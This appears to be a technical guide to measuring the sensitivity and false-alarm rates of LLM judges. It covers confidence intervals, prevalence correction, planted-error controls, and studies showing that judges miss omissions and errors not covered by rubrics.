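A judge that catches 20 of 20 planted errors has a measured sensitivity of 100%. But a judge with a true sensitivity of 83% would also catch all 20 about one time in 40 (0.83^20), so the test can't rule that out. The 95% exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval includes every true rate at which a result this high or higher, and a result this low or lower, would each occur at least 2.5% of the time.

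| Result | Measured rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 errors caught | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 errors caught | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 errors caught | 90% | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 errors caught | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 180 of 200 errors caught | 90% | 85% to 94% |
| No false alarms on 100 clean items | 0% | 0% to 3.6% |

Often the evaluator only wants to show that sensitivity is above some minimum, so the whole 5% can go on one side, which requires fewer items. Catching 59 of 59 items supports a sensitivity of at least 95%, because a judge with a sensitivity of exactly 95% would catch all 59 only 4.8% of the time. Supporting 90% takes 29 items without a miss, and supporting 99% takes 299.

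The evaluator has to fix the number of items in advance. Testing for a 95% catch rate requires 59 items if no misses are allowed and 93 if one is allowed. Starting with 59 and adding another 34 only if the judge misses one gives the judge two chances to pass, so a judge that catches exactly 95% of errors would pass about 7.5% of the time.

Published tests are sometimes much smaller than this. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of conversations, people found nine recurring faults, and the automatic gate meant to stop bad releases had caught two of them. The exact interval for the gate's sensitivity in that batch runs from 3% to 60%. In another batch the gate caught none of 23 defects, which is consistent with a sensitivity of up to 15%.

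### Several errors in one document

These intervals assume that each item is an independent trial, but five errors planted in the same report are not independent. If the report is long and confusing, the judge may miss all five. If it finds one, it may become more likely to flag the others, or it may stop looking. If it returns one verdict for the whole report, the five errors count as only one result.

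Suppose an evaluator plants five errors in each of 20 reports, and the judge catches 90 of the 100. Treating the errors as 100 separate trials gives an interval of 82% to 95%. But if all ten misses come from two reports in which the judge noticed nothing, the result is closer to 18 successes in 20 trials, which gives an interval of 68% to 99%.

Spreading the errors over several copies of a document solves part of the problem. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted up to 12 errors per paper but split them across three copies, four to a copy, to make the number in each more realistic. Errors in different copies can't affect each other in a single reading, but the copies still have the same length, subject and style, and the test's 357 errors come from only 30 papers.

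To allow for this, an evaluator can use a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole documents. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) drew 82 papers at random from its 82, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the result. It did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their permitted scope, resampled whole tasks in the same way.

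The bootstrap fails if the judge caught every error, because every resample will also show 100%. In that case, the evaluator can count documents instead of errors. If the judge caught all 100 errors in 20 reports, the evaluator would treat the result as 20 out of 20 and could safely claim a sensitivity of at least 83%.

### From a flag rate to an error rate

Let e be the error rate (the prevalence of bad outputs), s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate. The earlier expression for the share of outputs flagged, or flag rate p, then becomes:

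p = se + f(1 − e)

Collecting the terms in e gives p = f + e(s − f), and therefore:

e = (p − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the classic way to estimate prevalence when measurements contain errors.

Suppose a judge passes 97% of 1,000 outputs, so p is 3%, and its false-alarm rate is 1%. The number of bad outputs depends on its sensitivity:

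| Sensitivity | Estimated error rate | Bad outputs | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 3.4% | 34 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 8.3% | 83 | 21 | 62 | 9 |

All three judges give a pass rate of 97%, but the true rates are 98.0%, 96.6% and 91.7%. The reported rate is too low for the first judge, because its false alarms outnumber its missed errors, and too high for the other two.

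### When the correction breaks down

The correction divides by s − f. If the control set also contains the clean twin of every bad item, s − f equals Δ, the paired discrimination. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calls s − f by its older name, Youden's J, and recommends reporting it with an interval before relying on a corrected rate.

When s is close to f, small measurement errors cause large errors in the estimated error rate. If a judge with a sensitivity of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 20% flags 22% of outputs, the estimated error rate is 0.02/0.10, or 20%. If the judge had flagged 23%, the estimate would be 30%. If it had flagged 22% but its sensitivity were really 25%, the estimate would be 40%. If s equals f, no formula can recover the error rate from the judge's flags.

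The estimate can also be negative. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% that flags 3% of outputs has an estimated error rate of −2.4%, because it flagged fewer outputs than false alarms alone should produce. This may be chance, or the judge may raise fewer false alarms on the real outputs than it did on the controls. The usual remedy is to report zero, but this doesn't show that there are no errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets its estimate to zero whenever the flag rate is below 3.2%, its measured false-alarm rate. That figure comes from three false alarms on 94 items, so the true rate could be from 0.7% to 9%.

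If a judge does better than chance but flags nothing, the formula never gives a positive error rate. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when their gate flagged none of 100 conversations, although people confirmed 23 defects in them. They conclude that a gate which flags nothing cannot put a limit on the true error rate without independent data.

Known-bad controls are one source of such data. Since p is at least se, the error rate cannot exceed p/s, whatever the false-alarm rate. Suppose the judge that caught 45 of 50 planted errors flags none of 200 new outputs. The exact interval for p has an upper limit of 1.8%, and the one for s has a lower limit of 78%, so the error rate is at most about 2.3%, with at least 95% confidence. If the judge's sensitivity were 25%, the same result would give an upper limit of about 7%.

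Sensitivity and flag rate also have to use the same unit. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a gate catches about 20% of errors and flags 10% of conversations, half or more of the conversations could be faulty. But they measured the 20% on recurring faults, each of which appears in several conversations, and a gate might catch a fault in one conversation and miss it in another. They therefore offer the calculation only as an illustration.

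### How often a flag is right

A team that follows up flags wants to know how many of them point to real errors. This share is the positive predictive value:

share of flags that are right = se / (se + f(1 − e))

It depends heavily on prevalence. For a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| Prevalence of bad items | Flags that are right | Passed items that are bad |
|---|---|---|
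| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 49% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 82% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

If 1% of 10,000 outputs are bad, the judge catches 90 of the 100 bad ones. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 90 of its 585 flags are right.

The last row corresponds to a control set with one clean twin for each faulty item. In that set, 95% of flags are right, but this is weak evidence of how many will be right in use. The evaluator should instead measure s and f on the controls and use them to calculate the share of flags that would be right at a realistic prevalence.

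When errors are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are correct far more than catching more errors does. At a prevalence of 1%, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% increases that share from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead increases it to 48%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) makes the same point about uncorrected flag rates. Missing a given share of violations lowers the measured prevalence by about the same proportion whatever the true prevalence, but false alarms inflate it by a larger proportion as violations become rarer.

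### Intervals and the choice of controls

Lee and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to LLM judges and add a confidence interval. Their formula, turned round so that errors are the positive class, combines three sources of uncertainty:

variance of e = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − e)² f(1 − f)/g + e² s(1 − s)/b] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of outputs the judge scored, g the number of good controls and b the number of bad ones. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, after a few imaginary successes and failures are added to each count. These additions stop the interval from shrinking to nothing when the judge makes no mistakes on a small control set. In simulations with 1,000 outputs and 200 controls, the corrected intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did.

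The second term in the formula is the important one when errors are rare. Return to the judge that flags 3% of 1,000 outputs, and suppose it caught 60 of 100 bad controls and flagged one of 100 good ones:

| Controls | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 bad, 100 good | 0% to 6.9% |
| 1,000 bad, 100 good | 0% to 6.9% |
| 100 bad, 1,000 good | 1.4% to 5.8% |

With only 100 clean items, we can't tell whether the false-alarm rate is nearer 1% or 3%, and at 3% false alarms would account for every flag. Adding 900 clean items solves this problem, while adding 900 planted errors changes almost nothing.

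Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between the two types. In the notation used here, it is:

b/g ≈ p/(1 − p) × √((1 − s)/f)

For this judge, the rule gives about one bad control for every five good ones. Applying it requires rough values of s and f, which Lee and colleagues suggest estimating from a pilot with perhaps ten items of each type. Ten clean items are too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 5%, so a larger pilot is safer when errors are rare. The rule is also designed only for estimating the corrected error rate. An evaluator who wants a precise sensitivity, or a separate one for each type of error, needs many more bad items than the rule gives.

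Having experts check the judge's flags can be cheaper than adding 900 clean controls, and the calculation then no longer needs the false-alarm rate. If the experts confirm 20 of the 30 flags in this example, the judge caught 20 real errors in 1,000 outputs. At a sensitivity of 60%, this implies an error rate of about 3.3%, with an approximate interval of 1.8% to 4.9%.

Since the correction needs human labels, the evaluator might do better to skip the judge and estimate the error rate from those labels directly. Lee and colleagues compare the two uses of the same labels, assuming that the judge can score an unlimited number of outputs. With a large random sample of labels, the corrected judge gives the more precise estimate when:

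e(1 − e) > [e s(1 − s) + (1 − e) f(1 − f)] / (s − f)²

A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad items can meet this condition only if it is right more than 85% of the time, whatever the error rate. At 95% accuracy, it meets the condition only for error rates between about 6% and 94%. When the error rate is low, a judge must therefore raise very few false alarms to meet the condition. At an error rate of 3%, a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate would roughly halve the variance.

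Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini did meet it. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) reports a similar result for tests of whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. In those tests, a corrected judge beat human labels alone only if it had high sensitivity and a low false-alarm rate.

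### Judges whose error rates are known only within bounds

Evaluators don't have to choose between the judge and the human labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, combine them, using limits on the judge's error rates instead of single values. The method has three steps:

1. Experts label a small random sample of the model's outputs. The judge scores these and a much larger number of unlabelled ones.
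2. The labelled sample sets a lower and an upper limit for s and for f. Shen and colleagues use 75% credible intervals, which they calculate by starting from the assumption that every rate is equally likely. If the judge caught 8 of 10 bad outputs, the limits for s are about 60% and 88%. With 80 of 100, they tighten to about 75% and 84%.
3. A program searches for the values of e, s and f that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable, keeping s and f within their limits.

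Without the limits, this is ordinary maximum likelihood estimation. In large samples, it is never less precise than using the human labels alone. With few labels, it can give implausible estimates of the judge's error rates. The limits prevent this, but they introduce some bias if a true rate lies outside them.

On a set of toxic comments and a set of possibly unsafe replies, the limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best existing methods of the same kind. A version that sorts outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates separate rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains where there were fewest labels. Because these figures are for squared errors, a 30% reduction makes the typical error about 16% smaller, and a 9% reduction makes it about 5% smaller. The models in these tests were small or old.

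Limits in the wrong place cause a bias that doesn't shrink as the judge scores more outputs. Shen and colleagues studied this by fixing s and f at slightly wrong values. When failures are rare, an error in f shifts the estimate more than an equal error in s. At a failure rate of 3%, being one point off on f shifts it about 32 times as much as being one point off on s. Their theory covers only fixed values, not limits calculated from labels that the method reuses in its third step.

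An evaluator could use planted errors to set the limits on s and leave them out of the rest of the calculation. The method uses the share of bad items in the labelled sample as evidence about the real error rate, so replacing that sample with a control set that is half bad would pull the estimate towards 50%.

Putting the extreme values into the Rogan–Gladen formula is enough for a rough answer. If a judge flags 3% of outputs, its sensitivity is between 50% and 70%, and its false-alarm rate is between 0% and 2%, the error rate is between 1.5% and 6%. *ScopeBench* takes a similarly cautious approach with a judge that flags too much. Its main results are the violations that a program could verify and the uncorrected total, and it gives the corrected rate only as a sensitivity analysis, to show how much the answer depends on the judge's error rates.

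### Whether the rates carry over to real work

Both methods assume that the judge performs the same on the labelled items as on the real material. The Rogan–Gladen correction requires s and f to be the same on both, but the share of bad items can differ, so half the controls can be bad even if far fewer of the real items are. Intervals account for the uncertainty from having few controls, but not for the error introduced if the judge performs differently on the real material.

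The assumption fails if planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested this with code that describes digital circuits. Twelve models reviewed the same 42 designs with two kinds of bug. The real bugs came mostly from failed attempts by code-writing models, and the planted ones each changed a single operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Each set of 504 verdicts covers only 42 bugs, so the evidence is weaker than the totals suggest, but ten of the 12 models missed more real bugs than planted ones.

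The effect of using planted bugs in place of real ones depends on what the evaluator is estimating. The models' average sensitivity was 98.2% on planted bugs and 94.4% on real ones, and their false-alarm rate was about 21%. Correcting with the planted-bug sensitivity would lower the estimated error rate by only about a twentieth. But using it to predict how many real bugs the models would miss would give less than a third of the true number. The false-alarm rate was nearly the same in both tests, but both used the same correct designs, so the match doesn't show that the rate would hold for other code.

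False-alarm rates can differ greatly between sets of good work. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) audited a system that answers questions from databases and withholds answers it scores as unreliable. By another model's labels, it withheld 35.7% of the correct answers on the BIRD benchmark and 49.0% on Spider. They had rebuilt the prompts between the two tests, which may explain part of the change. About 7.4% of the Spider answers were wrong. If the system withheld 60% of wrong answers on both benchmarks, it would withhold about 50% of all Spider answers. Correcting that figure with the false-alarm rate from BIRD would give an estimated error rate of 58%, rather than 7.4%.

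A control set has a similar weakness if its clean twins are tidier than ordinary good outputs. The evaluator has checked and repaired the twins, while ordinary good outputs may contain odd phrasing or harmless omissions that the judge flags. The measured f is then too low, which makes the corrected error rate too high. Planted errors that are too easy to catch lower the corrected error rate by making the measured s too high. The two biases may partly cancel, but the evaluator can't rely on that. Even realistic planted errors bias s if they are easier or harder to catch than naturally occurring ones.

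The rates can also depend on which model the judge is scoring. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (s − f was 0.09) but did better on Qwen's (0.38).

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
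|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Correcting both models with the same s and f made the comparison worse than no correction, and the resulting interval excluded the true difference. With separate rates for each model, the interval no longer wrongly excluded it but was too wide to be useful. Another method starts from human labels on each model's own answers and uses the judge only to refine them. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

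An evaluator can test whether f carries over to real outputs by labelling a moderately sized random sample of them. Most real outputs are good, so a sample of 300 will usually include well over 200 good ones, and the judge's flag rate on these directly estimates f in use. Testing s is harder because the same sample may contain only ten or so bad outputs. If the judge catches three of those ten after catching 90 of 100 planted errors, the planted errors were almost certainly too easy. If it catches nine, the exact interval for s still runs from 55% to almost 100%, so a modest drop in sensitivity could go unnoticed.

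## Finding which kinds of error a judge misses

A judge's overall sensitivity is an average over the errors that the evaluator chose to plant. It can look respectable even if the judge misses nearly every error of one kind. In this invented example, a judge of email summaries faces 200 planted errors:

| Type of error | Serious errors caught | Minor errors caught | All caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount or date | 48 of 50 | 27 of 30 | 94% |
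| Invented statement | 38 of 40 | 26 of 30 | 91% |
| Missing condition | 3 of 30 | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| All types | 89 of 120 | 55 of 80 | 72% |

The overall figure of 72% doesn't show that the judge catches only one in ten missing conditions. It also depends on the mix of errors, just as it does on the mix of easy and hard cases. If half the errors in real use were missing conditions, the judge would catch only about 51%. An evaluator who had planted no missing conditions would have reported a sensitivity of 93%.

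To build such a table, the evaluator first lists the harmful errors, including omissions as well as misstatements. Each cell should give the number caught and the number planted, because a percentage alone doesn't show how many errors were tested. If a judge catches 3 of 30 errors, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity is 2% to 27%, which is clearly poor. If it catches none of five, the interval extends up to 52%. In a table with many cells, at least one will probably look bad by chance, so the evaluator should plant new errors of that type and test again before concluding that the judge tends to miss them.

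Each error type also needs its own flag rate on clean twins, because some types occur mostly in documents that the judge tends to flag anyway, as in Mohammadi's refund cases. If the judge explains its flags, a person can check whether the explanation names the planted error.

### An early test of 22 error types

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) measured how well the judges of the time detected each kind of error. GPT-4 Turbo answered a range of prompts and then planted errors of 22 types in the answers, from misspellings to wrong formulas. Graduate students checked every altered answer. The resulting set had 1,884 faulty answers and 516 with harmless edits.

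The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, now acting as the judge, missed the errors. When it scored one answer at a time, a miss meant giving the faulty answer the same score as the original. When it compared the two answers, a miss meant not preferring the original. When it had the original as a reference, a miss meant giving the faulty answer full marks.

| Judging setup | Long-form writing: missed | Facts: missed | Following instructions: missed | Reasoning: missed | Harmless edits that changed the result |
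|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 73% | 67% | 71% | 22% | 17% |
| Explanation, then score | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 29% |
| Explanation and score, with grading criteria | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 4% |
| Choice between two answers | 73% | 52% | 83% | 36% | 7% |
| Score, with the original as reference | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 37% |

In the simplest setup, 73% of the errors in long-form answers left the judge's score unchanged. The remaining 27% overstates how many errors it detected, because 17% of harmless edits also changed the score. The same judge missed only 22% of reasoning errors, such as a wrong sum, so a single average would have described neither kind of task well.

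Adding grading criteria made the judge miss more errors, possibly in part because it then scored from 1 to 3, which left little room for a small deduction. A scale of 1 to 5 helped slightly. Giving the judge a reference answer reduced the misses but also made it stricter, and it denied full marks to 37% of the harmless edits. With a reference, Llama 3 70B missed only 3% of long-form errors but denied full marks to 87% of the harmless edits.

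GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date. Tests of newer judges use different material, so the rates are not directly comparable, but they suggest that judges have become good at noticing wrong statements and are still poor at noticing omissions.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

Fox and colleagues found the clearest example of this gap with their 500 pairs of clinical notes. They gave a GPT-family model the transcript of a consultation and a note, and varied three choices. The judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered once, or eight times with the results averaged. This made eight designs:

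| Checks for missing facts? | Answer | Times asked | Pairs in the right order: added or altered content | Pairs in the right order: omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes/no | 1 | 87.5% | 50.0% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| No | Yes/no | 8 | 90.4% | 50.9% | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Yes | Yes/no | 1 | 79.2% | 53.9% | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Yes | Yes/no | 8 | 86.9% | 59.1% | 42.3% | 32.1% |
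| No | Score | 1 | 91.1% | 54.9% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| No | Score | 8 | 94.4% | 58.2% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Yes | Score | 1 | 89.5% | 58.5% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Yes | Score | 8 | 93.9% | 63.4% | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The percentages for pairs count each tie as half, so 50% means no detection. Ties were common. In the seventh design, for example, the judge gave both notes the same score in 63% of pairs and scored the note with the omission lower in only 27%.

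All eight designs scored 79% to 94% on added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% on omissions. None was useful for checking single notes, because the two designs that flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions also flagged about a third of the clean ones, and the others flagged both kinds at similar rates.

Even the best design, in the last row, had trouble with some kinds of omission. It put 68% of the pairs in the right order when the missing fact was critical, 59% when it was supporting, and 57% when it was peripheral. How much of the fact remained elsewhere in the note made a larger difference. The design ordered 69% of the pairs correctly when nothing remained, 61% when a fragment did, and 53% when the note still contained a full restatement.

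The gap between the two kinds of error also appeared when a Gemini model ran two of the designs. It scored 95% and 96% on added or altered content, and 55% and 68% on omissions. It was more useful on single notes, though, and with one design it flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of clean ones. The poor results for single notes may therefore not apply to every model.

### Why the usual remedies failed

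Three changes each raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by only about four to five percentage points on average: asking the judge to look for missing facts, using a score, and taking eight answers. Rewording helped slightly in one case, Composo's own production judge, whose instructions said that omissions were not errors. Deleting this line did not help, but telling the judge to report omissions raised the share of faulty notes it flagged from 13.1% to 25.6%. It flagged 12.1% of clean notes under either wording.

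The researchers also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. In one search, the winning prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones, so reporting only the first result would have been misleading.

These failures occurred when the researchers ran the judges without step-by-step reasoning and with a short limit on their answers, to keep costs realistic. When they let one of the plain designs reason at length, its share of correctly ordered omission pairs rose from 57% to 67%. The remedies might therefore have done better with longer reasoning, although reasoning alone did not make the judge as accurate on omissions as on added or altered content.

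Fox and colleagues suggest that omissions are hard to catch because a judge can check a false statement in the note against the transcript, but a missing fact leaves nothing in the note to check. They cite an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, which traces the difficulty to attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates one part of a text to another. Attention works on text that is present, so it can't directly pick out a gap. Marking each gap with a placeholder recovered much of the lost accuracy in that benchmark, but an evaluator can't place the markers without already knowing what is missing.

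### Turning omissions into things to check

If this explanation is right, a judge should do better when it has a list of facts to look for. The researchers tested two methods that supply one. The first is a pipeline with four steps:

1. A model lists the medically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the severity of the rest, leaving about 38.
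3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The second method uses a single call. In an early search, GEPA had written a prompt that told the judge to list the facts and then check each one. The prompt performed poorly at first because the judge had no room to list and check them. With a large reasoning allowance, the judge used the same prompt and gave most clean notes a perfect 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower.

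| Result | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions flagged | 72 of 293 (24.6%) | 108 of 293 (36.9%) |
| Notes with critical omissions flagged | 60 of 151 (39.7%) | 89 of 151 (58.9%) |
| Clean notes flagged | 3 of 112 (2.7%) | 7 of 112 (6.2%) |
| Added or altered content: pairs in the right order | 66.1% | 97.8% |
| Information in a flag | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |
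| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

For the single call, a note counts as flagged if at least two of three runs flagged it. Individual runs flagged 39% to 41% of notes with omissions and 6% to 10% of clean notes.

The list accounts for only part of the improvement. On a held-out set of notes, a plain judge ordered 57% of omission pairs correctly. Adding the fact list to its prompt raised this to 63%. Using a separate verdict on each fact, in a simpler version of the pipeline, raised it to 79%. How the pipeline combines the verdicts also matters. Flagging a note when any critical fact was absent caught 20.6% of the held-out notes with omissions. Averaging the same verdicts into one score, which a single omission hardly lowers, caught only 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

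The pipeline is weak at catching false statements because an invented sentence doesn't remove any fact from the list, so a team using it would also need to run an ordinary judge. Both methods still miss most omissions, and they almost always fail when the main statement of a fact is gone but the note repeats the fact elsewhere. The pipeline caught none of 57 such omissions, and the single call caught four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce. In one example, an abnormal finding is missing from the examination section, but the doctor's conclusions still refer to it, so the judge finds it when it checks the whole note.

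A careful reader may still find the fact, but in 55 of 61 cases the remaining mention was under a different heading, so someone who read only the relevant section would miss it. Checking each section for the facts it should contain might catch these errors, but the researchers have not tested this.

The evidence for both methods has other limits. The researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, and no independent clinician labelled the omissions as documentation failures. On ten notes where the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, a physician who did not know which system had given which verdict agreed with the pipeline every time, but that physician was one of the authors. The lead author also works for Composo, which sells evaluation tools.

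The original cut-offs failed on the notes from commercial products described earlier. Among notes in which a review had found no failures, the pipeline flagged 22.4% and the single call flagged 44.2%. After the researchers reset its cut-off, the single call caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions and flagged 5.2% of the notes without them. The ordinary judge caught 29.9% and flagged 9.8%, so the gap between the two was much smaller than on the planted errors.

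### Errors that the grading criteria leave out

A judge may also miss an error because its instructions don't cover it. Farrow, Li and colleagues studied this in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), using three medical benchmarks that score each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. They planted 13 types of error in answers by OpenAI's o3 model, then had a judge score each original and its faulty version against the same rubric. In one example, increasing a drug's dose a hundredfold did not change the score.

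The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie. The judge did best on HealthBench, where it put 59.9% of pairs in the right order, counting ties as half. There, the original scored higher in a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 types, and the judge's preference was statistically indistinguishable from chance for six types.

The severity of an error did not predict whether the rubrics detected it. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, assessed a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they concluded that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed strongly about wrong doses and numerical thresholds, but these were among the errors the rubrics detected least well. Rubrics more often covered mistakes their writers could anticipate, such as telling a patient with an urgent problem to wait.

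A separate experiment supports the idea that judges catch errors mainly through specific criteria. On difficult errors, a judge with detailed rubrics put 79% of pairs in the right order. When the researchers removed the criteria that checked particular facts, this fell to 66%, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Changing the judge made less difference. Ties remained the most common result on HealthBench when Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 did the grading.

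The researchers tried two repairs. The first added a criterion for each of the 13 error types. The judge then caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but it also frequently flagged real studies as fabricated, especially recent ones. The second split each answer into claims and searched the web for support. On 380 pairs that had tied, it flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but also at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified that the original answers were correct, so some of the flags on them may have been right.

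An evaluator can look for this kind of gap before running the judge. For each type of error in the table, they check whether any criterion would require the judge to mark the answer down. If none would, a better judge model is unlikely to help much.

### Errors outside the evaluator's list

A table of error types can't show whether a judge misses a type that isn't in the table. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoided a fixed list by starting from the claims in 623 papers accepted at a major machine-learning conference. A model picked out each paper's main claims, then changed the text so that one of them no longer held. The error could be anything that undermined the claim, such as a flaw in the method or reasoning.

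The same model then tried to find the error in a new session, and the researchers discarded every error it found or judged too easy. This left 39% of the errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and 7% of those that GPT 5 wrote. The final set has 713 pairs of a paper and a planted error, 448 with Gemini's errors and 265 with GPT 5's, and some papers appear in both groups. Two human annotators checked a sample of 58 and agreed that 57 were genuine errors.

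Five models then read the papers as PDFs, and each could point to as many as ten suspicious passages, in order of importance:

| Model | Error in its first choice | Error in its first three | Error in its first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

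The filtering made the set hard on purpose, so these rates do not estimate how many errors the models would catch in ordinary papers. All five models did worse on GPT 5's errors than on Gemini's, perhaps because fewer of GPT 5's survived the filter. GPT 5 found 30.9% of its own errors and 44.0% of Gemini's. The scoring also does not penalize a model for the nine or ten passages that do not contain the planted error, so a model could score well and still cause a lot of wasted checking. Newer models have since replaced all five.

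The method is still useful for finding error types missing from a table. An evaluator can let a model plant errors freely, keep the ones the judge misses, and have a person sort them into types. If several misses have something in common, that type becomes a new row. The evaluator then has to plant new errors of that type to measure the judge's sensitivity to it, since sensitivity measured only on errors the judge missed would be zero.

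### Judges that do not follow the criterion

Even when the criteria cover an error, the judge may fail to apply them. One way to test this is to keep the answer fixed and reverse the criterion. An answer that satisfies "recommends seeing a doctor" should fail "does not recommend seeing a doctor". Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this for 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers by Gemma and Llama. A small model, Qwen2.5 7B, judged all the answers.

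| Verdicts on the original and reversed criteria | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed, as they should | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Satisfied" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| "Violated" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |

The judge seldom changed its verdict, and nearly all the failures were cases where it returned "violated" both times. It may tend strongly to reject answers. It may also be that some of the reversed criteria were not exact opposites, although the researchers inspected them by hand. For example, an answer that never mentions a drug fails both "recommends the drug" and "warns against the drug", so "violated" would be right both times.

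The researchers also kept the criterion fixed and changed the answer. Another model wrote one answer to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. Of 493 pairs, the judge got both answers right in 186 and both wrong in 88. It accepted both answers in 107 pairs and rejected both in 112. Overall, it rejected 60% of the bad answers and 41% of the good ones, for a Δ of 0.20. Mistakes by the model that wrote the answers could have lowered Δ.

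Both results come from one small and fairly old judge, so they are weak evidence about current judges. The test is easy to repeat, as long as exactly one of the two criteria must be true, as with "the answer has at most 100 words" and "the answer has more than 100 words". If the judge gives the same verdict on both, one verdict must be wrong, and nobody has to label the answer to know this.

### Human reviewers as a baseline

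A judge's blind spot matters more if human reviewers would catch the errors it misses. Evidence on whether they would is thin and varies with the task. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors, so they did not share the judges' particular weakness at catching omissions.

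In the published studies that Fox and colleagues collected, people caught about 25% to 92% of errors, depending on the task and whether they had the source document. Xi and colleagues point to controlled studies in which expert peer reviewers overlooked major errors in scientific papers and recommended accepting them.

The best methods for clinical notes caught 25% to 37% of omissions. That is close to the physicians' rate in the first study, but the rates are not directly comparable because the physicians read messages instead of notes and did not have the source document. In a fair comparison, people would review the same items as the judge with the same evidence, and the evaluator would also record their false alarms. Breaking down people's results by error type shows where human review would add most. If people catch most missing conditions and the judge catches few, a team can have people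 check for those and leave wrong amounts to the judge.

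## Improving detection: better evidence, step checks and rule-based checkers

Once the controls show which errors a judge misses, the evaluator can try to fix the judge. The table lists five fixes in the order to try them. Adding evidence comes first because no instruction or panel of judges can reveal a fault that doesn't show in the material the judge is given. Changing the model is often quickest, but it comes last because a new model can't make up for missing evidence either.

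| Repair | Main cost | New error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Show the judge the evidence | Longer inputs and access to records | Trusting a source that is wrong or incomplete |
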